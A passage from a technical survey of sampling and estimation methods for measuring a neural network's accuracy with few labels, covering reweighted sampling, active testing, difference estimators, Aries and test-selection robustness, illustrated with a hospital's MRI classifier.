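In **2-UPS** (two-stage unequal probability sampling), the tester first picks a stratum j with probability ψ_j, the sum of its inputs' p_i, and then picks one of its N_j inputs uniformly at random. The estimator is again that of Hansen and Hurwitz, with selection probability ψ_j / N_j, which is the average p_i in the stratum.

### When a confident answer is wrong

Reweighted estimates depend heavily on failures that the score did not predict. A failing input whose selection probability is a fiftieth of the average counts as 50 failures. With 200 labels, it adds 50/200, or 25 percentage points, to the estimated failure rate. Four such failures would add 100 points, so the estimated accuracy could be negative.

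Suppose 0.5% of the hospital's images are failures of this kind. A sample of 200 has about a 2% chance of containing one. In the other 98% of samples, which contain none, the estimated failure rate is half a point too low on average. The rare jumps of 25 points make up for that exactly, so the estimator is unbiased. But the hospital draws only one sample, so its error will most likely be small but could be about 25 points.

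Such jumps also make experimental results harder to interpret. With 30 repetitions, there is a 45% chance that at least one sample contains such an input, and a single one is enough to produce an RMSE of about 4.5 points. A method's measured error therefore depends partly on whether a jump occurs. Guerriero and colleagues saw many jumps with 2-UPS, so they also report an error based on the median of the squared errors, which ignores them. By that measure, 2-UPS guided by confidence looks normal on an MNIST network where its RMSE was by far the worst. For a hospital, the RMSE is the better measure because it includes the risk of a jump.

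SUPS showed fewer spikes. One likely reason is that it still distinguishes between inputs within a stratum. If a failure has a confidence of 0.95 in a stratum where the average is 0.99, its score is five times the stratum's average, so SUPS is five times as likely as 2-UPS to select it and gives it a fifth of the weight. Failures with a confidence of 0.9999 would get far more weight under SUPS, but 30 repetitions would almost never include one. The results may therefore understate SUPS's true variance.

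A tester can limit the damage in two ways. One is to mix in random draws, as DeepEST does. If a fifth of the draws in SUPS were random and the estimator used the mixed probabilities, no failure could add more than 2.5 points with 200 labels. The other is to change the estimator. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, a study of code models, describe the Hájek estimator:

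estimated failure rate = (sum over the sampled inputs of y_i / π_i) / (sum over the sampled inputs of 1 / π_i).

Dividing by the total weight of the sample instead of by N keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. This introduces a small bias, but the estimate varies less when the probabilities are very unequal. It does not solve the problem, though. If the other 199 inputs have an average weight of 1, the confident failure, with a weight of 50, still adds 50/249, or 20 points.

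### The DeepSample experiments

Guerriero and colleagues compared the five methods with simple random sampling, CES and DeepEST on 11 networks. Nine are classifiers, three each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two are the steering networks from the 2019 experiments. To avoid inflated accuracies, they trained the classifiers from scratch and kept a large part of each dataset out of training (60,500 images for MNIST, 33,500 for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for CIFAR-100). The classifiers' accuracy on these unseen images ranged from 57% to 95%.

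The DeepSample paper used confidence, LSA and DSA as scores for the classifiers. For the steering networks, it used LSA and the errors of two autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input. An image that an autoencoder reproduces poorly is probably unusual. Every combination was run 30 times with 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels, making 33,000 runs in total.

They ranked the methods by how often each was among the best three in a particular setting, such as large samples or accurate networks. The last column of this table adds up each method's places in their 24 published rankings for accuracy estimation, half by RMSE and half by the median-based error. The failure counts are for 200 labels, with confidence as the score where a method uses one.

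| Method | Failures found, MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Top-three places for estimation (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRS | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 | 22 |
| GBS | 28.2 | 68.4 | 86.2 | 13 |
| Simple random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 12 |
| SUPS | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 | 11 |
| RHC-S | 70.6 | 106.0 | 142.3 | 10 |
| CES | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 | 4 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 | 0 |
| 2-UPS | 69.5 | 108.9 | 141.5 | 0 |

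SSRS did best for estimation. SUPS and RHC-S offered the best trade-off between precision and failures found. SUPS placed in 23 of the 24 rankings for that trade-off and RHC-S in 22. The two hardly differ, as the variance formula predicts.

The text of *DeepSample* says that CES is never among the best three methods for estimation, but the published rankings contradict this. CES has the best overall RMSE for the steering networks, and it takes three more top-three places in the rankings for the two autoencoder scores. Those three places are weak evidence for CES. The autoencoder errors were poor guides to failure, and CES and random sampling, which don't use a score, rank higher whenever the score misleads the other methods. The overall first place is stronger evidence, and it fits the good results on steering networks that Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues reported.

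A count of top-three places doesn't show how large the differences are. Guerriero and colleagues warn that the best three may be practically equal, and their significance tests mostly confirm this. They conclude that all the methods estimate accuracy about equally well, apart from DeepEST and 2-UPS, which do worse. On the steering network Dave-orig, with LSA guiding the sampling, the median-based error was 0.4% for SSRS, 3.2% for DeepEST and 4.2% for 2-UPS. Simple random sampling often ranks near the top, particularly with large samples and inaccurate networks, although it uses no information about the inputs. A tester who only wanted an accuracy figure would have gained little from the more elaborate methods in these experiments.

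Random sampling was also the steadiest method. Its error was lowest with 800 labels on every network, as it should be. But 2-UPS guided by confidence had its lowest error with 50 labels on one MNIST network, and for GBS guided by one of the autoencoders, the lowest error was with 200 labels on both steering networks. Rare spikes could explain the 2-UPS result, because a method looks precise at any budget where the 30 repetitions happen to miss them.

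The comparison left out DeepEST's combined variant, which had given the best estimates in 2021, so DeepEST's poor results may not contradict the earlier ones. The confidence variant gave poor estimates in both studies. It also lost much of its lead in finding failures, since SUPS guided by confidence found nearly as many on MNIST and slightly more on CIFAR-100. With the surprise scores, DeepEST kept a clear lead on MNIST, finding 73 failures with DSA and 36 with LSA, while SUPS found about 25 with either.

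Sampling by confidence found the most failures in 243 of the 270 classifier settings, but DSA gave the lowest RMSE most often, in 112 settings, compared with 85 for LSA and 73 for confidence. The hospital would have to use confidence anyway, because DSA and LSA require training data that the vendor doesn't share.

SSRS may not keep its lead on other kinds of networks. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) found that SSRS had the highest errors of all the methods tested on DistilBERT, a small language model.

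### Sampling as part of a repair cycle

The extra failures are useful only if someone uses them, for example to retrain the network. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) proposes a cycle called DAIC for a network already in use. An automatic tool checks the network's outputs without labels and predicts its accuracy. When the prediction falls more than 5 points below the accuracy measured before release, or below a required minimum, engineers select inputs with DeepEST, have them labelled, and use them to estimate the accuracy and retrain the network.

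They ran eight cycles on MNIST with 1,000 new images in each, and from the fourth cycle on they swapped the labels 2 and 7. The network's accuracy dropped from 86% to 70%. A checker that relied on the network's internal values kept predicting about 86% and never flagged the drop. Another checker, which also used information about which digits could appear on which of three forms, predicted 68%. DeepEST then estimated 71%, and by the seventh cycle retraining had raised the accuracy to 89%.

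The test favoured the second checker because 2 and 7 belonged to different forms. If the researchers had swapped 3 and 8, which share a form, its rules about the forms would not have caught the errors. The engineers also labelled 500 of the 1,000 images each time DeepEST ran. A random sample that large would have had a standard error of only 1.4 points, so the experiment shows that the cycle can work but not that it needs DeepEST.

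## Active testing: choosing labels one at a time

Gradient-based sampling uses each new label to decide which of ten strata to sample next. A parallel approach from machine learning chooses individual inputs instead. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) use a second model to predict where the tested network goes wrong, and can retrain this second model as labels come in.

For the hospital, the second model would be another classifier of MRI images, which first estimates the loss of the vendor's network on each unlabelled image. The loss measures how bad an output is. For accuracy, it is 1 for a failure and 0 for a right answer, so the expected loss is the probability of failure. If the vendor's network classifies an image as benign and the second model gives "malignant" a probability of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3. The tester then draws one image at random, with probability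 proportional to its expected loss, has it labelled, updates the second model if practical, and draws again from the remaining images.

### The LURE weights

This selection favours likely failures, so a plain average would understate the accuracy. The correction comes from Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, who derived it for choosing training data but also recommended it for evaluation. They call it the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). Let y_m be the loss on the input picked at step m, and q_m the chance that this step had of picking it. Then

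estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over m of v_m × y_m,

v_m = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1).

At step m, N − m + 1 inputs are still unlabelled. If they all have the same chance of being picked, the part in brackets is zero and the weight is 1, so LURE reduces to the plain average. If the chosen input was twice as likely to be picked as under a uniform draw, the part in brackets is −1/2 and the weight is about one half.

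The factor (N − n)/(N − m) weakens the correction when the sample is a large share of the dataset. If the tester labels everything, the factor is zero, all weights are 1 and the estimate is exact. With 100 labels for 10,000 images, the factor stays between 0.99 and 1 and has little effect.

LURE takes a weighted average of the same step-by-step estimates that DeepEST averages equally. Each estimate is unbiased, so any average with weights fixed in advance is unbiased too. Farquhar and colleagues show that a plain average gives more weight to the results of early picks. For example, if 50 inputs are chosen uniformly from 300, the first result gets a weight of 1.16 and the last gets 0.84. LURE gives later estimates more weight so that each result has an expected weight of 1, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that this lowers the variance under a mild condition. DeepEST could adopt these weights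 without changing how it selects inputs.

Suppose there are four images and the network misclassifies only image A, so its failure rate is 25%. The second model estimates that the network is three times as likely to fail on A as on each of the others, and we can label only two images.

| Outcome | Chance | Weight of A | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drawn first | 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% |
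| A drawn second | 0.3 | 0.56 | 28% |
| A not drawn | 0.2 | none | 0% |

The estimates average 0.5 × 33.3 + 0.3 × 27.8 = 25%, which is correct. An unweighted average would be 40%. The typical error is 13 points, compared with 25 for simple random sampling, which gives either 0% or 50%.

Now suppose the second model wrongly rates A only a third as likely to fail as each of the others. The sample contains A just 23% of the time, and the estimated failure rate is 100% or 117% when it does. The average estimate is still 25%, so LURE remains unbiased, but the poor second model raises its typical error to 46 percentage points.

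### Why draw in proportion to the expected loss?

Each drawn input contributes its loss divided by the product of N and its selection probability. If the tester could draw inputs in proportion to their true losses, this ratio would be the same for every input drawn, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that a single label would then give the exact average loss. For accuracy, the tester would have to draw only failures, each with probability one over the number of failures, and would therefore already have to know the accuracy.

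In practice the loss is uncertain until the label arrives. Writing L_i for the uncertain loss on input i, and ignoring the small effect of removing labelled inputs, the variance of one draw is

(1/N²) × (sum over i of E[L_i²] / q_i) − (average loss)².

The estimator's variance is lowest when q_i is proportional to the square root of E[L_i²]. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule instead of making q_i proportional to the expected loss. The two rules nearly agree when the second model predicts the loss with little uncertainty, as it may for a steering angle. They differ for accuracy, where each loss is 0 or 1. L_i² then equals L_i, so the best q_i is proportional to the square root of the chance of failure, as for the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator.

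The 2021 rule for accuracy samples inputs in proportion to the chance of failure itself, which alone gains nothing over random sampling. Kossen and colleagues add a floor that can make the rule much more efficient, by keeping each input's probability of being drawn to at least a fifth of what it would be in a uniform draw. Suppose the second model correctly assigns a 0.1% chance of failure to 9,000 images and 99.1% to the other 1,000. Without the floor, each of the nine or so failures among the 9,000 would count as 100 failures if drawn, and the relative efficiency would be 1.00. With the floor, each would count as about six, and the relative efficiency would be 0.08, close to the best possible 0.07.

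### Measured savings

Kossen and colleagues tested image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, drawing a new pool of 1,000 test images for each of 1,000 repetitions. The second model was an ensemble that averaged the predictions of five to ten networks similar to the tested one. They estimated the cross-entropy loss, which for one prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. A few confident mistakes dominate this loss, so random sampling estimates it poorly. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. They also estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the savings were similar.

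These savings are based on the median squared error, which is barely affected by the rare large errors that reweighting can produce. Kossen and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they averaged the logarithms of the squared errors, but taking logarithms also reduces the influence of large errors. The savings may be smaller when measured by mean squared error.

Whether active testing needed fewer labels than random sampling depended on the choice of second model. In an experiment with a classifier trained on only 250 clothing pictures, using the classifier's own probabilities to guide the selection did worse than random sampling. A random forest, a simple model that combines many decision trees, did best, and Kossen and colleagues attribute this to its making different mistakes from the classifier. A network's own probabilities don't reveal the errors it makes confidently, but a different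 model may predict another label for those inputs. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five small networks worked better than a single larger one.

This is awkward for the hospital, which has neither the vendor's training images nor many labels of its own. It could use a competitor's classifier or train one on public scans. If it leaves that model unchanged, it can order all the labels in one batch, because the draws no longer depend on the results. Kossen and colleagues left the ensembles unchanged in their large experiments, so most of the measured savings came from the second model and not from learning during the test. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) later applied the approach to language models.

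*Active Testing* doesn't mention CES. Its experiments compare active testing with random sampling and with an older method that can draw the same input more than once. Fogliato and colleagues do mention CES, but they wrongly cite it as an example of a method that collects labels iteratively.

### Replacing missing labels with predictions

If the second model is good enough to guide the selection, its predictions might also replace the missing labels. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) uses them this way. Its estimate (ASE) is the expected loss under the second model, averaged over all N inputs. The labels serve only to train that model, so the estimate uses no weights and doesn't jump. An unlucky early draw doesn't permanently distort the estimate either, whereas LURE can't revise the weight of an input already picked.

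Without weights, the tester doesn't have to select inputs at random and can take the most useful one each time. XWED, the selection rule in the 2022 paper, favours inputs on which the members of an ensemble confidently disagree. If half of them are sure that a scan is malignant and the other half are sure that it is benign, a label will show which half is right. But if every member gives both classes 50%, the scan is probably ambiguous and a label adds little information. XWED also weights the disagreement by the loss, so disagreements that hardly affect the estimate count for little.

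On the same three image datasets, with 2,000 test images and up to 50 labels, ASE had much smaller errors than LURE or random sampling. The second model, an ensemble trained on 40,000 images of the same kind, was fixed in this experiment, so ASE's estimates came entirely from that training and used none of the test labels.

That is impressive but risky, because nothing in the estimate corrects the second model's errors. Kossen and colleagues also tested a digit classifier trained without sevens on data that included them. ASE beat both alternatives when the second model was retrained regularly, but ASE and LURE both did poorly when it wasn't. A hospital moving a network to new scanners would need to use its labels to check both models.

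### The difference estimator

The difference estimator does this check. Let g_i be the predicted chance that the network is right on input i, made without using the new labels. Under simple random sampling,

estimated accuracy = (average of g over all N inputs) + (average of h − g over the n labelled inputs).

The first term is the kind of estimate that ASE gives. The second measures the error in the predictions and corrects for it. Survey statisticians have long used this estimator, and *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

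Suppose a network classifies three of five images correctly. Its true accuracy is 60%, but the average predicted accuracy is 80%. The tester labels one image at random.

| Image | Prediction g | Result h | h − g | Estimate if this image is labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 20% |

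The five possible estimates average exactly 60%. Their average would equal the true accuracy with any predictions, because a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the predictions' average error. Although the predictions here are 20 points too high on average, using them reduces the variance of the estimate to 0.172, from 0.24 for the plain result of one label.

The variance with n labels is that of h − g divided by n, so a constant error in g does not affect it. Using g can lower the variance only if g tends to be higher for the inputs that the network gets right. For the hospital's 10,000 images, predictions of 97.5% for the confident group and 60% for the doubtful group give a relative efficiency of 0.75. Adding 2.5 points to every prediction leaves it at 0.75. If the two predictions were swapped, the estimate would still average 90%, but the relative efficiency would be 1.75.

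A tester can guard against this by multiplying g by a number λ in both terms. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states that the estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and that a suitable λ never increases the variance. Setting λ = 0 removes the predictions and leaves the plain average. When N is much larger than n, the best λ is the covariance of h and g divided by the variance of g. The tester has to estimate this value from the labels, which introduces a small bias.

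The difference estimator also comes with a simple confidence interval, which CES lacks. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a 95% interval of

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (h − g)/n + variance of g/N).

The second term allows for the N inputs themselves being a sample of future inputs. With 100 labels and the correct predictions, the hospital's interval is ±5.1 points, compared with ±5.9 for the plain average.

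### Strata or predictions?

The hospital could use the same predictions to form strata before labelling or in the difference estimator afterwards. Fogliato and colleagues compare these options in a framework with five steps: predict the chance of a correct answer for every input, group the inputs, sample from the groups, label the sampled inputs and calculate the estimate. They prove that if the predictions are right, k-means clustering on the predictions alone gives the best strata for proportional allocation.

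Stratifying by the predictions and using them in a difference estimator remove roughly the same part of the variance, the part that the predictions explain. On the same images, proportional allocation and the difference estimator both had a relative efficiency of 0.75. Combining them adds almost nothing, because predictions within a narrow stratum are nearly equal and leave little to correct.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this on 34 tasks with CLIP, taking the predictions either from the tested model's own confidence or from a larger CLIP model. The table gives relative efficiencies for six of the tasks. None of these versions needs extra labels.

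| Dataset | Difference estimator, own confidence | Difference estimator, larger model | Proportional strata, own confidence | Proportional strata, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| PCam (tissue slides) | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
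| Dmlab Frames | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Predictions from a stronger model saved far more labels than the tested model's own confidence, which agrees with the results of active testing. But neither helped on the two medical datasets. CLIP is a general-purpose model, so a network built for MRI might do better, but the hospital can't assume it will save labels.

Stratifying is safer, because proportional strata never did noticeably worse than random sampling, while the difference estimator lost efficiency on some tasks, sometimes by a quarter or more. Calibrating the larger model's predictions removed these losses and brought the two methods level, at 0.38 each on CIFAR-10, but calibration needs many extra labels. The difference estimator has the practical advantage of working on a random sample that is already labelled.

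The best result in the detailed figures is 0.11, on MNIST with Neyman allocation. The best result for CIFAR-10 is 0.20, a fivefold reduction, whereas Fogliato and colleagues report a tenfold reduction at the start of their paper.

Their results also bear on CES, which uses the last hidden layer too. When they formed ten strata from that layer's values instead of from confidence, they gained little on CIFAR-10 (relative efficiency 0.95) and ImageNet (0.97). They gained much more on MNIST (0.47), and on the tissue slides (0.91) they did slightly better than with confidence. This isn't a direct test of CES, which matches neurons one by one instead of forming clusters, but it shows that the layer's extra information is hard to use without knowing which parts predict failure.

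### Active selection with confidence intervals

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* combines LURE with the difference estimator. Besides the second model that guides the draws, it uses a cheap predictor that supplies a guessed label, and so a guessed loss, for every input. The estimate is

(1/n) × sum over m of v_m × (loss − λ × (guessed loss − average guessed loss)),

where the average runs over all N inputs. The subtracted part averages zero after reweighting, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The draws favour inputs where the whole bracket is likely to be far from zero, because those are the inputs on which the guess doesn't settle the matter.

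Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested it on four tables of numerical data and two image collections, with up to 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. It had a lower median squared error than random sampling, LURE and ASE in almost every case. ASE was sometimes better with very few labels, and on one image collection the version with λ = 1 only matched random sampling.

Plain LURE did worse than random sampling on both image collections. One of them was CIFAR-100, where it had halved the number of labels needed in a 2021 experiment. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suspect that their second model, a single small network, predicted the losses poorly. The 2021 experiment used an ensemble of ten large networks.

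They also prove that their estimator, which includes LURE as a special case, has valid confidence intervals when the sample is large. The proof requires every input to have a minimum selection probability. In the experiments, the intervals reached the intended 90% coverage, in some cases only after many labels. With 100 labels, the hospital should be cautious about these intervals, because a sample that misses the heavily weighted failures makes both the estimated failure rate and its standard error too low.

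Active statistical inference, a method by Zrnic and Candès, has the same weakness. It collects labels where a model is least certain and then corrects the estimate. According to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), it clearly beats prediction-powered inference with randomly chosen labels when the uncertainty scores are good, but gives noisy estimates and wide intervals when they are poor. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) address this by learning from the data how strongly to follow the scores. They apply their method to breast cancer images and other data.

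The predictions can also come from other models' results on the same inputs. *CollabEval* (2026) fills in a model's missing scores this way and uses the labelled scores to correct the errors. When labels were scarce, its intervals were over 20% narrower on average than the baseline's, and the baseline would need more than 50% extra labels to narrow its intervals that much. CollabEval's intervals contained the true value close to the intended 90% of the time, while intervals based on the filled-in scores without a correction did not.

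All these intervals require the tester to fix the number of labels in advance. A hospital that checks its results as they come in may want to stop as soon as the interval looks narrow enough. If it checks an ordinary 95% interval five times, adding the same number of labels each time, the chance that at least one of the five misses the true accuracy is about 14%. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true accuracy, so the hospital can stop whenever it likes. Its intervals are wider than ordinary ones at any given number of labels.

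The method in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) checks existing labels for mistakes, using confidence sequences with unequal selection chances. It typically needed far fewer checks than other methods with the same guarantee. It is less clear how much active selection helps when inputs arrive in a fixed order and the tester decides for each one whether to have it labelled. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis according to which uniform sampling may do about as well in this setting.

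## When the data have shifted

If a hospital's patients and scanners matched the vendor's, it could rely on the vendor's accuracy figure without labelling any scans. Testers label new data because they suspect a distribution shift, a difference between the network's training data and the data it receives in use. But a shift can also make the signals used to select inputs unreliable. In the 2019 test on mislabelled digits, stratifying by confidence did three times worse than random sampling.

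*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for each input stays the same, as when a new scanner produces grainier images. In a label shift, the classes occur in different proportions, but the images within each class look the same. Suppose a network is right on 95% of benign scans and 80% of malignant ones. Its accuracy is 94% in a screening programme where 5% of the scans are malignant, but 89% in a cancer clinic where 40% are.

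Neither definition covers cases where the correct label for the same image changes, as it would if the hospital's pathologists called borderline tumours malignant and the vendor's called them benign. The swapped digits of 2019 were an extreme case of such a change.

Simple random sampling and reweighted methods such as DeepEST stay unbiased under any of these shifts, though reweighted estimates can become much less precise if the score no longer predicts which inputs fail. CES, PACE and DeepReduce lack this guarantee, and a shift may change their bias without warning. Methods that label no new inputs are the most vulnerable, because they have no new results to correct their assumptions.

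### How Aries estimates accuracy without new labels

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Aries*, estimate accuracy on new data from the existing labels of an older test set. They assume that a network is about equally accurate on old and new inputs that are equally far from its decision boundary, where its prediction switches from one class to another.

Nobody can measure this distance directly in a large network, so Aries uses dropout. Engineers often switch off a random share of the neurons at each step of training, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them. They normally switch all the neurons back on for predictions. Aries leaves dropout running and classifies each input 50 times. If the input lies far from the boundary, the predicted label should stay the same, but near the boundary it may change from run to run. The label variation ratio is

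LVR = (number of runs that give the most common label) / (number of runs).

Despite its name, a high ratio means little variation. The tester sorts the inputs into groups, called buckets, by this ratio. The default is 50 buckets, but three are enough for an example:

| Runs that agree, out of 50 | Share of the old images | Accuracy on the old images | Share of the hospital's images |
|---|---|---|---|
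| All 50 | 70% | 98% | 60% |
| 40 to 49 | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| Fewer than 40 | 10% | 60% | 15% |

Aries makes two estimates. The first multiplies each bucket's old accuracy by its share of the new images:

0.60 × 98% + 0.25 × 80% + 0.15 × 60% = 87.8%.

This is the formula for stratified sampling, except that the accuracies come from old labels instead of new ones. The second estimate starts from the old overall accuracy, here 90.6%, and reduces it in proportion to the share of images on which all runs agree:

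90.6% × 60/70 = 77.7%.

The final answer is the average of the two, 82.7%. (The worked example printed in *Aries* weights the buckets by their old sizes, which contradicts the algorithm printed beside it.)

The second estimate relies on an observation by Hu and colleagues that accuracy rises in a straight line with the share of fully agreed inputs. But the formula holds only if that line passes through zero, so that halving the share halves the accuracy. In the example, the network is still right on most of the images where the runs disagree, so the formula probably exaggerates the drop.

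The hospital would need a network with dropout layers and the results from a labelled test set. The vendor wouldn't have to hand over its images, since each bucket's accuracy and share are enough.

### How accurate Aries was

Hu and colleagues tested Aries on two networks for CIFAR-10 and two for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They first split the ordinary test images randomly into two halves and used one half to predict accuracy on the other. Both of Aries's estimates were within about a percentage point of the true accuracy. They then used versions of the test images altered by 13 transformations, such as fog, blur, added noise and changed contrast. Across the 52 combinations of network and transformation, the final estimate was off by between 0.03 and 2.60 percentage points.

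| Network | Average true accuracy on altered images | Average error of first estimate (points) | Second estimate | Aries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| ResNet101, Tiny-ImageNet | 57.5% | 7.1 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| DenseNet121, Tiny-ImageNet | 49.4% | 8.8 | 7.4 | 0.8 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, Aries's two estimates are each off by 7 to 9 points, and Aries does well only because the errors cancel. The first estimate was too high in 48 of the 52 cases, and the second was too low in 48. The first is too high when the network gives consistent but wrong answers on altered images. For VGG16, accuracy on the fully agreed images fell from 99.57% to 95.10% when the images were brightened, so the method's basic assumption failed even under this mild change. The method doesn't ensure that the two errors are equal in size, and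 a hospital would have to label some scans to check.

The cancellation also depends on the settings. With 50 buckets the average error was 0.61 points, but with 10 it was 2.62 and with 150 it was 1.61. When dropout switched off 90% of neurons instead of 50%, the average error for VGG16 rose from 0.9 points to 16. Hu and colleagues recommend 50 buckets and 50% dropout because these settings did best on the same altered images they used to judge the method. A hospital could not repeat this tuning on its own scans because it has no labels for them.

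The test is also easier than real use because the altered images are copies of the labelled test images that Aries used to estimate its bucket accuracies. Images from new patients would differ in anatomy as well as in quality.

Aries beat two other label-free methods in 50 of the 52 cases, but these were weak baselines. One counts an answer as right if the network's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. Its estimate was off by more than 50 points on ResNet101, whose confidence rarely reached the threshold. The other, Meta-set, makes many altered test sets and fits a formula that predicts accuracy from how far the network's internal values shift on each set. One version was off by an average of 147 points on VGG16, so some of its estimates must have fallen outside the range from 0 to 100%.

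Hu and colleagues also compared Aries with random sampling, CES and PACE at budgets of 50 to 180 labels, and Aries was closer to the true accuracy in 96 of 128 cases. This is less surprising than it sounds because, at ResNet101's accuracy of 57.5%, random sampling has a standard error of 3.7 points even with 180 labels, so any method whose errors happen to stay below one point will usually be closer. Neither CES nor PACE consistently beat random sampling on the altered images.

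### What unlabelled data can't reveal

Aries can fail badly if someone deliberately alters the inputs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could push images towards or away from the decision boundary, which would put them in the wrong buckets.

A change in the correct labels is a more basic problem. Suppose two hospitals have identical scans, but their pathologists use different criteria for malignancy. The network gives the same outputs for both hospitals, so any label-free method must give the same estimate for both, even though the network's true accuracy differs. Aries would probably have failed in this way on the swapped digits. A network that has learned to classify an 8 as a 0 can do so consistently in all 50 runs, so Aries would report an accuracy close to that on the old test set, when the true accuracy was below 80%.

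The hospital could catch both problems by labelling 100 scans chosen at random. It could then use each scan's bucket accuracy as the prediction g in the difference estimator, which would correct the average error in those accuracies. Using Aries this way is much safer than relying on two errors to cancel.

### Deliberately misleading images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Hu, Guo and colleagues, much the same team, studied how selection methods fail on difficult inputs. They created two kinds of misleading images for ten networks on five datasets. The network classifies the first kind correctly but with great uncertainty. For digits, its highest probability had to be at most 0.5 and at most 0.01 above the second highest. The network misclassifies the second kind with high confidence, above 0.95 for digits.

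Hu and colleagues made these images with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution. It first makes 200 variants of an ordinary test image by changing the contrast or brightness or adding blur or noise. In each round, it keeps the variant closest to the goal and combines and alters others, for up to 200 rounds. A limit on the changes is meant to preserve the picture's meaning. They then added as many of these images to the test set as their labelling budget allowed.

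Fault detection became much worse. Selecting the 10% of test inputs on which the network was least confident had found 70% of the failures that a selection of that size could contain. After the researchers added the images that the network classified correctly but with low confidence, the figure fell to 9%.

But the study used the misleading images only to test methods for finding failures. It tested CES and PACE on ordinary test images, so it doesn't show how either performs under a shift. Reweighted estimators would stay unbiased, but the confident failures would probably cause more of the rare large jumps seen with 2-UPS.

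Hu and colleagues varied the hidden layer that supplies the neuron values for CES and PACE. At each of 14 budgets from 50 to 180 labels, they recorded which method's estimate came closest to the true accuracy. The table gives the average share of these comparisons that each method won, with ties counted as wins for both.

| Layer used by CES and PACE | CES closest | PACE closest | Random sampling closest |
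|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 49% | 3% | 49% |
| Second from last | 44% | 19% | 38% |
| Third from last | 34% | 26% | 39% |

With the last hidden layer, which the original CES paper recommends, CES only tied with random sampling. On the two CIFAR-100 networks, random sampling won 86% and 79% of the comparisons, which fits the bias that CES showed on that dataset in other studies. PACE's 3% is hard to reconcile with the results in the original PACE paper, where it usually beat both CES and random sampling. The best layer differed between networks, and a hospital couldn't identify the best one without the labels it is trying to avoid collecting.

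### Fifteen methods and five kinds of shift

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tested 15 selection methods, including CES, PACE, DeepReduce and DeepEST, on 13 networks that read digits, predict steering angles, judge whether film reviews are positive or detect malware in Android apps. Of their 30 settings, 13 used ordinary test data and 17 used shifted data:

- **Corrupted data:** digits, driving images and reviews with noise or other damage.
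- **Adversarial data:** inputs altered to fool the network.
- **Temporal shift:** apps from 2018 and 2019, tested on a malware detector built for apps from 2017.
- **Natural shift:** data from another collection, such as customer reviews instead of film reviews.
- **Label shift:** different class proportions, such as 80% malware.

The shifted test sets are described as half ordinary and half shifted data, which is a milder shift than a hospital would face if all its scans came from a new machine. The budgets were 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels. Methods with a random element were run three times and the others once.

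Two of the 15 methods select for diversity. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, had studied whether varied sets of images contain more distinct faults. They describe each image by the internal values of VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, and rescale each value to run from 0 to 1. If the rows of a matrix V are the descriptions of the images in a set S, the geometric diversity of the set is

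G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ),

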